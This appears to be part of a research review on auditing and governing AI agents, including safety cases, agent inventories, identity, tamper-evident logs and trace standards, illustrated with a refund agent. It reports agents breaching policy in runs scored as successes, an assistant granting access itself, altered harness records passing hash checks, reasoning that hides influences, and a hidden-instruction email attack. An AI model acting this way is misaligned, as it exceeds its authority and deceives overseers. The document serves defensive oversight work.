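Huang demonstrates the ledger on 456 published runs from τ²-bench, a follow-up to τ-bench. In these runs, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps simulated telephone customers. Adding checking methods one at a time increased the number of runs with at least one apparent failure:

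| Method added | Runs flagged so far | Example of what it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's check of the outcome | 231 | The customer's fault remains |
| Written policy rules | 391 | The agent restores a line whose contract has ended |
| Check that an action fits the known facts | 401 | The agent sells extra data after telling the customer there is plenty left |
| Monitor trained to predict failure | 407 | A long run is heading for failure |

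The agent broke the rule against restoring a line with an ended contract in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. A limit on failed outcomes therefore doesn't limit policy breaches, and someone also has to measure the breaches among apparently successful runs. Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so it missed these breaches too, and its agreement with the benchmark isn't independent confirmation. It caught 161 of the 231 failed outcomes but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

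Huang then replayed the 30 restorations through a gate, software that blocks forbidden actions, and the gate rejected them all. The gate meets the exact standard for this rule if every relevant call passes through it and it has the contract record. But an agent with the gate is a new deployment, and the recordings don't show what the agent would do after the gate blocks an action. Likewise, if the retailer moved its $200 limit from the prompt into the refund tool, earlier tests wouldn't show how the agent responds when the tool rejects a payment.

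Applied strictly, this rule would make the retailer start again after every prompt edit. Huang allows for a separate argument that old evidence still applies, but gives no general method for making one. An obvious first step is to replay the same complaints with both versions.

The residual is whatever the evidence leaves open. It includes requirements that the evidence doesn't establish, requirements that nobody has written down, and the 49 runs that no method flagged, which may contain failures that none of the methods checks for. Considerable doubt remained even where no violations were found. The agent never broke the rule against making several tool calls in one message, but the 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Counting tasks instead of runs, Huang could only put the violation rate below 2.6%.

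The demonstration is better evidence that the methods find different problems than of how often agents misbehave. It doesn't show that the agent broke policy in 407 of 456 runs. Four of the rules depend on fault information that the agent never received, and they account for 307 of the 540 rule violations behind the 391 figure. The rules are also one interpretation of the policy, and Huang used simplified versions of the checking methods.

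### Updating the case while the agent runs

A dynamic safety case changes as evidence arrives from live use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. Their recent version uses counts from operation to update estimated probabilities.

Suppose the retailer treats its test results as equivalent to one breach in 2,000 refunds, or 0.05%. Reviewers then find three breaches in 1,000 live refunds. Adding the counts gives four in 3,000, or 0.13%, so the retailer should reopen its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The estimate depends on how much weight the retailer gives the tests. If it counted them as only 200 refunds, at the same 0.05% rate, the new estimate would be 0.26%.

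In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) attach monitors to individual claims. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence falls below a set level, the software reopens the claim. After a change to the system, engineers sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new evidence for the last two groups. So far, the researchers have built only the design stage, which they tried on a scenario with a robot inspecting a nuclear store.

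That robot is much easier to analyse than the refund agent. It patrols four fixed points, has three operating modes, and slows down or stops at two radiation thresholds. Software can check every possible sequence in a mathematical model of this behaviour. Engineers could do the same for the refund tool's approval rule, but they have no comparable model of how a language model will respond to every possible complaint.

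An agent can also help produce the evidence about itself. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that security practice assumes people are analysing something that plays no part in the analysis. Agents now write tests, summarise evidence and explain their own actions. If the refund agent wrote the summaries that reviewers read, an error in them could hide a mistaken payment. Reviewers should therefore check the payment records directly.

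Automatic updates also create practical difficulties. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists too much incoming evidence, the complexity of revising arguments automatically and a lack of common standards.

Recent reviews find that the connections between tests, monitoring and audit records are still weak. Mirto and colleagues found no adequate rules for deciding when a change detected by monitoring should invalidate earlier evidence. If refunds doubled one afternoon, the retailer's staff would see it on the dashboard but would have no way to tell whether last month's tests still counted. Regulators ask for traceability and control of changes, but are much less specific about how to combine traces, monitoring results and human overrides into evidence a reviewer can assess. Of the 35 reviewed papers that dealt mainly with regulation, only six involved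 runtime monitors, though these counts measure how much researchers have published rather than how well the methods work.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports approval and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the official investigator, Haddon-Cave, who found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of confirmation bias.

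*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, as claiming that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. That comparison is weak evidence that the cases caused harm, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway. But language models may make the paperwork problem worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that a case written with AI can look coherent even if nobody involved understands it. They consider a good safety case necessary but not sufficient evidence of understanding. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain and challenge the case, but haven't yet tried those tests.

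Defenders of assurance cases reply that the people writing a case can build opposition into the process. *Assurance 2.0* recommends recording defeaters throughout and writing a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. It considers outside reviewers a good defence against bias but notes that they usually arrive late. The retailer could ask an internal auditor to argue, from complaints and traces, that more than 1 in 1,000 refunds breach policy. It could also decide before release to withdraw the claim after a single unapproved refund above $200, which would make it harder for managers to explain such a breach away.

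The robotics trial offers some support for this reply. The search for defeaters led the team to drop its plan to deploy the agent and instead ask only whether to fund more controls. The team also kept a withdrawn assumption in the case so that later reviewers could see what had changed. But the company was fictional, so nobody lost money by waiting, and the method's developer supported the team.

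No published study appears to show that assurance cases improve outcomes for AI agents. The evidence is thin even in older industries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases work (*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*). *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because methods vary so much between fields and useful statistics are hard to obtain.

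Business agents may be easier to study than aircraft because they make far more decisions and fail more often. A company with many agents could randomly choose which teams write an assurance case before release, then compare breach rates in live samples. Reviewers would need to read those samples without knowing which teams had written a case.

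## How does an organisation know which agents it runs and when one has changed?

The refund agent's assurance case depends on the retailer knowing what else can pay its customers. Suppose the retailer's help-desk software includes an assistant that can issue store credit, and nobody has listed it. A customer could collect $150 from each agent for the same order without either agent exceeding its limits. To rule this out, the retailer has to keep a list of its agents and notice when one changes.

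### Why ordinary inventories miss agents

IT departments usually list servers, applications and user accounts, but an agent may not appear as any of these. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs the AI governance company Roval, describes three kinds of agent that go unnoticed. Developers build agents as side projects and forget to turn them off when they change jobs. Departments, acting on their own, connect agents to outside tools. Software suppliers add agents to products that companies already use, often switched on by default, and a single product may contain ten.

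An agent that runs under a person's account is especially hard to spot. Baum says identity software won't show that an agent is using someone's permissions 200 times an hour.

Baum believes that "I don't know" is probably still the most common answer when a board asks how many agents the company runs, but he gives no figures to support this, and his company sells a remedy.

A company can search for agents in several ways, each with blind spots:

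| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List accounts, access keys and connected apps | Agents with their own credentials | Agents using a person's login |
| Monitor network traffic to model providers | Agents on the company's own machines | Agents in a supplier's cloud |
| Check suppliers' contracts and settings pages | Agents in purchased software | Features that a supplier adds later |
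| Search business systems' logs for unusual activity | Agents that work faster than people | Agents that rarely run |
| Ask staff | Side projects and departmental tools | Agents whose builders have left |

Baum's company monitors network traffic. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, favours logs from identity and business systems. An organisation keeps these logs even when a vendor hosts its agent and holds the agent's traces.

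The retailer can protect its payments before it has found every agent. It can start by listing every account with permission to issue refunds or store credit, then find out who or what uses each one. This would reveal the help-desk assistant, although it might miss a harmless agent that summarises meetings.

### What a register entry should contain

Baum recommends that a company classify each agent both by how risky its intended behaviour is and by its "blast radius", the damage it could do with the access it has. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, by a seller of identity products, recommends naming a business owner and a technical owner, and checking periodically that both are still right. The refund agent's entry might look like this:

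| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owners | Head of customer service; lead engineer |
| Purpose | Settle complaints about damaged and returned goods |
| Configuration | Number 14, with the version of each component |
| Permissions | Read orders, refund up to $200 without approval, email customers |
| Data | Names, addresses, order histories |
| Risk | Moderate chance of a wrong refund; up to $10 million a month in unapproved payments |
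| Evidence | Test results and reviewed refunds, each with its configuration number |
| Next review | 1 March, or sooner after a listed change |

The permissions and configuration fields should come directly from the live systems. If an engineer has to copy them by hand, the register will be wrong whenever someone forgets.

### Giving each agent its own identity

A register entry is of little use if the agent's actions appear in the logs under someone else's name. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. An auditor then can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

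Whether the agent also needs a person's identity depends on whom it is working for. Vinay Thakker, technology chief at KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity alone. If it's doing a task for one person, each request should carry both identities, and the agent should be able to do only what both have permission to do. The refund agent normally works for the business, but if a manager asks it to investigate a particular order, the logs should include her name too.

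Knowing who made a request doesn't settle what the agent may do about it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an assistant built to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent data owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends recording the agent, the person, the resource and the one action the person has authorised, with that authority expiring if the agent doesn't use it.

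For the $340 coat, the manager would authorise one refund of $340 on one order. The payment system would accept the authorisation once. If it paid the customer but timed out before confirming, an identical retry would return the original receipt instead of paying again. The manager should also approve with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey on her phone, because otherwise the agent might approve its own request.

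**Short-lived credentials** limit the damage from theft. The refund agent handles about 70 runs an hour. If the payment system limited a thief to that rate and each refund were $200, the thief could take about $3,500 with a stolen credential that expired after 15 minutes, or $10 million in a month with one that never expired. Thakker also recommends a proxy, software that attaches the credential to each call so that the agent never holds it. But if several agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs. Neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access, so the retailer also needs a way to revoke that access quickly.

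### NIST's ten design tenets

On 27 October 2026, Booth and three co-authors published ten tenets for systems that manage agents' identities, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on NIST's website. They follow a February concept paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked companies such basic questions as which details an agent's identity should include. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets under a few themes, which would apply to the refund agent as follows:

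| Theme of the tenets | Application to the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it | Refunds appear under the agent's name, with a link to the team that runs it |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | It can refund an order but not change bank details, and its credentials soon expire |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | A manager approves refunds above $200 |
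| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The payment system, not the model, enforces the limit |
| A tamper-evident trail records its actions, and the agent can't alter it | The agent can't delete or rewrite its own refund records without leaving signs |

The tenets work together. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions to refund somebody else's order, checking the agent's identity wouldn't stop the payment, because the agent has permission to issue refunds. The payment system would also have to check that the order belongs to the customer whose complaint the agent is handling. Security engineers call it a confused deputy attack when an outsider gets a trusted program to misuse its authority.

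Companies can build much of this with existing standards. NIST's August post names OAuth 2.0, which gives software limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own verifiable identities. Another standard, DPoP, ties a credential to a secret key, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the key.

Other parts are less mature, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. For example, an agent's permissions should narrow each time work passes from one agent to another, but the specifications for this are still emerging. Companies also have little control over the agents their customers use. The retailer might not know whether a person or a shopping agent sent a complaint, especially if the customer shared her password with the agent. NIST says work on linking such agents to their users is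 at an early stage. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without thinking, and that there may be no standard for preventing this.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre starts such a project. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems. In its newer documents, NIST calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", following a September 2026 executive order, so a search for "AI agent" may miss them.

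### Recording every configuration

An agent can keep the same identity while its behaviour changes, so its traces also need a configuration number. Engineers should record the versions of the prompt, model, tools, permissions, policy rules and data index (the searchable copy of documents the agent consults). The harness can then attach a single number identifying that combination to every trace.

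The data index is easy to overlook. Suppose the retailer extends its returns deadline from 30 to 60 days on Monday, but the index doesn't update until Wednesday. The agent would refuse valid claims for two days, even though its model, prompt and code hadn't changed. If the traces recorded the index version, an auditor could quickly find the cause. Otherwise, the refusals would look like mistakes by the model.

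A hosted model is harder to track because the retailer doesn't control it. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, note that a provider can replace a model without changing its name, or route requests differently, while the agent appears to work normally. The retailer can record the name the provider reports but can't check which model is running. The retailer should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, but the provider may eventually withdraw it, and the retailer could then no longer rerun an old complaint on the model that handled it.

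The retailer could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if it found one that was good enough. Otherwise, it can run the same few hundred test complaints through the agent every week and look for changes, although it will need statistics to tell a real change from the agent's ordinary variation.

### Moving rules out of the prompt

Retailers can make model changes less disruptive by enforcing more rules in code. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) rebuilt a prototype agent that writes investment briefings about Korean companies. They moved its rules from the prompt into "contracts", versioned files and code that specify the requirements for each answer. The code determines which company a question is about and which of 113 approved facts the model may use. It also blocks answers that leak internal data or recommend buying or selling. If an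 answer breaks a contract, the code can replace it with an answer built from a template.

Ahn and Kim first tested the contracts on 30 questions with the template system alone, and every check passed. They then broke one scenario in seven ways, such as removing a source link, and the right check caught each fault. The checks can therefore detect violations, but seven faults are too few to estimate how many they would miss.

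Next, three hosted models each answered the 30 questions three times. The checks that the code enforced passed in all 270 runs. The models' own writing sometimes broke the rules, and the harness caught and recorded those failures. The code's perfect score is unsurprising, since it selects companies and facts in the same way whichever model writes the answer. This consistency means the retailer could change models without losing its evidence about the rules that the code enforces.

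Ahn and Kim also compared ways of enforcing the rules. When the rules were only in the prompt, some investment recommendations and internal data reached the reader. The harness blocked them all and gave a useful answer in all 120 cases. A separate filter added to the agent also blocked them, but it refused too often, and only 88 of 120 answers were useful. The researchers tested only one agent and chose the questions and rules themselves. They checked whether answers used approved facts, but not whether the right facts had been approved or whether the investment analysis was good.

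The retailer could write contracts for its refund limit and returns deadline, but it could not easily write one for deciding whether a blurred photograph shows a cracked kettle. Reviewers would still have to check a sample of those decisions after each model change.

### Which evidence survives a change?

Suppose the retailer has tested the refund tool's limits, reviewed 3,000 live refunds without finding a breach, measured its grader's error rates and had testers attack the agent. It then considers five changes:

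| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to replace |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests of rules in the refund tool | Reviewed refunds, attack tests, grader's error rates |
| Edited prompt | Tests of the refund tool; probably the grader's error rates | Attack tests; reviewed refunds, unless a comparison finds few changed decisions |
| New tool for store credit | Tests showing what the refund tool blocks | Hazard analysis, attack tests, reviewed refunds, any claim about total payments |
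| Refund limit raised from $200 to $500 | Tests of the block on second refunds; probably reviewed refunds up to $200 | Tests of the limit, attack tests, evidence about larger refunds |
| Business customers added | Tests of the refund tool; reviewed refunds to existing customers | Any failure rate for all customers combined |

**A new model** means that only the evidence about code still holds. It can also make existing permissions riskier, because a more capable model may find new ways to use them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports a related concern from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group. The group uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose abilities change while its authorisation stays the same. The retailer should therefore review the agent's permissions when it changes the model, even if nobody has requested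 new permissions.

A prompt edit may weaken the evidence gathered before it without making that evidence worthless. Suppose the retailer replays 3,000 complaints with the old and new prompts and gets the same decision every time. It can then be 95% confident that the edit changes fewer than about 1 in 1,000 decisions. Its earlier review of refunds had already shown, also with 95% confidence, that the old breach rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If the replay resembles live use, the retailer can add the two limits and be at least 90% confident that the new rate is below about 2 in 1,000. It would need more reviews to restore its original claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

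**A store-credit tool** would let the agent refund $200 and then add $100 in credit for the same order, so the retailer needs one limit that covers both kinds of payment. The retailer also has to retest refund decisions, because the model now has another option when handling a complaint.

**A higher refund limit** removes a check that may have been hiding the agent's mistakes. Until now, staff have reviewed every refund above $200 before payment. If they rejected 30 of the last 1,000 that the agent proposed between $200 and $500, the new limit would let through mistakes in about 3% of such refunds. The most the agent could pay out without approval would also rise from $10 million to $25 million a month, which might attract more fraud.

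**A new customer group** can invalidate evidence even when the configuration number stays the same. If business customers receive 5,000 refunds a month, the retailer would need about 18 days to collect 3,000 of them for a separate review. Software that looks only for changes to the agent would not prompt that review. The register entry should list outside changes that require a review, including new customers, a new returns policy and new kinds of fraud.

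### Recalculating assurance automatically

Lupo and colleagues built software that does some of this sorting. It separates the evidence from the policy for judging it, so a change to either triggers a new verdict. A claim sits at the top of a tree, with objectives and risks below it and tests at the bottom. The software stores each result with the configuration that produced it and uses only results that match the current configuration.

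The software averages the results of each test, then combines those scores using weights set in the policy. If an essential test fails, the whole claim fails even if the average is good, and if required evidence is missing, the verdict is "inconclusive". The policy specifies whether work then stops or continues with a recorded exception.

The researchers tried this on RepoAudit, an agent that looks for bugs in code. They ran it on one small test, 40 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 40 times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When they made the policy stricter without changing the evidence, the verdict changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". When they changed the model, the software discarded the old model's results and returned "inconclusive", as intended.

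Producing a new verdict after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 separate verdicts took at most 1.62 seconds, within the five-second limit the researchers had set in advance. However, the 1,000 cases were copies of one set of evidence on one computer. The researchers also didn't measure whether RepoAudit found bugs accurately, or compare the software with another way of tracking evidence.

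These times exclude collecting new evidence, which is the slow part. For the refund agent, the software could withdraw the old verdict almost immediately after a model change, but staff would still need 100 hours to review another 3,000 refunds. The software also can't react to a model change that the provider hides. Like Huang's ledger, it would set aside earlier results after every prompt edit, even a spelling correction.

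### Retiring an agent

When the retailer retires the refund agent, it should first stop new runs, then pass unfinished complaints to staff. Next, an administrator should revoke every credential and turn off any schedule that starts the agent. Thakker warns that a short-lived credential may come with a refresh token, which can keep obtaining new ones. If the administrator revokes only the short-lived credential, the agent could regain access minutes later.

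The retailer should keep the configuration history, prompts and policy documents along with the traces, approvals and payment records, because a configuration number is of little use if nobody can find what it refers to. If a vendor hosts the agent, the retailer needs to export the traces before the contract ends. The traces matter even more once the provider has withdrawn the model, since they may then be the only evidence of how it behaved.

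Some agents never go through this process because nobody remembers that they exist. Kantara's list of risks includes identities left behind after an agent's retirement and unused credentials that attackers could exploit. The retailer can find many of these by looking for credentials that nothing has used for several months, but that search would miss abandoned agents that still run every night. To find those, the retailer can compare the owners in its register with the list of people who have left or changed jobs. It can then suspend any agent that nobody agrees to take over.

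## What must an agent's records contain for an audit to reach a verdict?

A retailer can keep every trace and still be unable to settle a dispute about one refund, because the traces may omit the detail needed to settle it. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for the record. Each condition corresponds to a question the auditor will ask and has two measures.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
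|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; how much of the run is missing |
| Checkable policy | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record can settle; delay before it reveals a violation |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
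| Protected evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A single measure of a record's completeness can mislead. If reconstructing a refund call takes its time, order, amount and result, a log that keeps only the time of every call includes all the calls but only a quarter of the necessary fields. A record with 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand. Unless the harness logs the start and end of each phase, a gap can also mean that the phase never happened.

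Nian and colleagues consider a run auditable if these measures meet thresholds that the deployer chooses, but give no guidance on choosing them. If each of the refund agent's 50,000 monthly runs issued a refund, a 99% threshold for recorded actions would allow 500 refunds to go unrecorded. The disputed refund could be among them, so the retailer should require 100% for payments.

### A disputed refund

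Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to pay refunds, and its policy requires a person to approve the amount of any refund above $200 before payment. A customer returns a damaged, clearly worn $340 coat, and the manager agrees to refund $240. The month's accounts show that the agent paid her $340.

| Time | Thin log | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | No entry | Sam Reed, in customer service, asks the agent for a full refund on order 7731; configuration 14 |
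| 10:03 | Refund tool called | Amount: $340. Approval: none. Result: blocked |
| 10:09 | Approval recorded | Manager approves $240 for order 7731 |
| 10:10 | Refund tool called | Second attempt. Amount: $340. Approval: the one from 10:09. Result: paid |
| 10:11 | Email sent | Email confirms a refund of $340 |

An auditor with only the thin log can't tell whether the agent followed the policy. The first call may have paid the $340 before anyone approved it, which would violate the policy. Or the manager may have approved $340 and forgotten, in which case the second call complied.

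With the fuller record, an auditor can conclude that the payment broke the policy, because the manager approved $240 and the agent then paid $340. The blocked attempt and the retry show that the refund tool enforced the limit at first, but accepted the same amount once the agent could cite an approval.

The configuration number helps explain why the payment went through. Suppose the refund tool in configuration 14 checked that an approval existed but not what amount it covered, and engineers have since fixed this. An auditor who tested only the current tool would wrongly conclude that the payment was impossible. Sam Reed's request shows where the $340 came from. People still have to decide who should answer for the mistake, but the records show them who and what was involved.

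### When a missing field makes a policy uncheckable

Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a policy: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the result is undecidable. For example, if the approval system never stored amounts, the retailer couldn't check whether any approval covered the refund that followed, even if it logged millions of other events.

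The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a decidable policy as one whose required fields are all in the record. This definition is sometimes stricter than an auditor needs. If it's certain that nobody approved a refund, the auditor can call the refund a violation without knowing what amount an approval would have covered. The rule also applies only to policies that a program can check, such as approval limits, and not to those that require judgement about meaning, such as "never reveal anything that could identify a customer".

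An undecidable result isn't a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a company has no record of an approval because it lost an hour of its approval log while moving data. The approval may have existed, so the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

Zhao also extends the method from single actions to claims about many actions. The retailer's claim that "a person approves every large refund" is too vague to check. Zhao would require the retailer to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The retailer could instead claim that every refund above $200 in March followed an approval for the same order and amount under version 3 of its policy, and name the agent's trace, the approval log and the payment ledger as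 its records.

A single large refund without an approval contradicts the claim that every large refund was approved, provided that the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim is harder. If the auditor has only the harness's own log, and it shows an approval for every large refund, the agent could still have issued an unapproved one that the harness left out. The log would look the same either way, so it can't support the claim on its own.

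Zhao also distinguishes a confirmation from an approval. In the same invented case, a user clicks to confirm an email in the agent's chat window, but the server that grants permissions has no record of permitting it. The email violates the policy, which requires permission from that server. For the same reason, the retailer's approval system should record the manager's decision directly rather than rely on the agent's account.

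### Append-only logs, hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues assign level 0 to a record that anyone could change without detection. Level 1 is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. An administrator who controls the storage may still be able to replace an entry.

A hash chain (level 2) makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different code. In the log that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers its own contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Three entries from the coat dispute might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

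| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $340 blocked | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves $240 | 7c1e | 93af |
| 3 | Refund of $340 paid | 93af | d208 |

If somebody changes the $240 in entry 2 to $340, the entry's hash becomes, say, b41c. That no longer matches the 93af stored in entry 3, so a checking program reports a break. But a forger with full access could also recalculate the later hashes, and the new chain would pass. Deleting entry 3 would also go undetected, because the remaining two entries would form a valid chain.

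To catch these changes, the retailer has to give the latest hash, d208, to someone outside its control. Neither forged chain would end in d208. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent permission system that can export the latest hash for this purpose.

A digital signature (level 3) lets outsiders check an entry without trusting the system that stored it. The logging system signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those contents. But whoever holds the secret key can sign a false entry. If the retailer signs an old log today, the signature can't reveal earlier changes.

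All these methods protect an entry only after the harness writes it, so they can't show that the entry was true or that the harness recorded every event. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software can also leave gaps in an agent's records. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the widely used coding harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Most harnesses kept better records. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

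### Comparing two records

Careful reading doesn't reliably expose a false record. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked models and people to judge both versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, voting by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

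Dai and colleagues had more success with a second record, which the harness couldn't edit. It captured all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then looked for entries that appeared in only one record. In the strictest test, with the matching rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it found the calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

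An attacker who knew the rules could still evade them by copying a genuine sentence to another place in the record. All 35 such attempts succeeded until the researchers tightened the check. The tests also covered only coding tasks that lasted up to seven minutes.

The payment system's ledger already provides a second record of the refund agent's payments. If the traces show 49,998 refunds and the ledger shows 50,000, staff have at least two payments to investigate. They should also look for refunds in the traces that never reached the ledger. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that outsiders could check independently, so the retailer would probably have to build this comparison itself.

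### Is it practical to record this much?

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all from tools they developed. The first is a code scan of six open-source agent projects, which reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but none of the findings shows whether a record could settle a dispute.

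The raw count may also be too high. When a newer version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives. Many of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the false-positive rate may have been lower for the other projects.

A checking layer called Aegis holds each tool call before it runs, compares it with policy, and then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. This added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also recorded each call's arguments, result and policy decision in a signed hash chain, but it didn't capture the full chain of delegation.

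False alarms may be a bigger problem than delay. Aegis stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If the refund agent makes three calls per run, the same rate would interrupt about 1,800 legitimate calls a month. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had chosen those attacks in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle fraudsters who adapt.

The third tool is meant to show who did what when logs are missing. It adds a statistical pattern to each agent's text as the model writes it, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each part. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a harder test with all identifying labels removed, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was 21 to 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. This could give an investigator a lead, but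 it couldn't establish whether the manager approved $240 or $340.

Nian and colleagues haven't combined the tools in one complete audit or tested them on commercial systems. Their evidence shows that better recording is feasible, but not that it would produce reliable verdicts in a real company.

### What current trace standards omit

The retailer doesn't have to invent its own format for traces. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data, so that different products can read each other's records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes a run as a set of spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to an agent. The conventions cover some of what the coat dispute required:

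| Evidence | Place in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Agent's name and version | Fields to fill in when available |
| Model that produced the response | Recommended field |
| Order and refund amount | Field for tool-call arguments |
| Messages and the agent's instructions | Optional fields that a company has to turn on |
| Manager's approval and what it covered | No field |

According to an analysis by TinyFish, a software company, the conventions have no approval field. The retailer could add one, but other companies' tools couldn't interpret it. The agent's version number is useful only if engineers change it every time they edit the configuration. The conventions standardise only what a trace describes, so the retailer would still have to protect the stored traces against tampering.

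The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. An earlier version had renamed the field for the model's provider, according to a history of the changes by the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep using their old version by default, so a company's traces may contain both names. An auditor who searched for only one would then miss some runs.

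A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, deals with authorisation more directly. Zhao notes that the draft requires tamper-evident records and that, under its rules, a confirmation in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorisation by itself. However, its minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a refund log could meet the minimum without containing the amount.

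### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

A trace may include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which can be very useful to an auditor. If the refund agent had written that the manager approved only $240 but that the tool would probably accept $340, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the agent had not simply misread the number. The auditor could conclude much less from reasoning that contained nothing suspicious, because models often leave out what influenced them.

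In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints in prompts and checked whether models mentioned using them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out. Similarly, the refund agent might pay a customer because she threatened to leave a bad review, but write only that her photograph showed damage.

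Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the model's action changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that simple versions of this test exaggerate the effect, because disrupting the format of the reasoning can change the action by itself. Replacing part of the reasoning with neutral filler showed that the content had a modest but reliable effect. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which reasoning had more influence on problems that required more computation, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to difficulty. Most refund decisions are easy, so the agent's reasoning may influence them less than it would harder problems.

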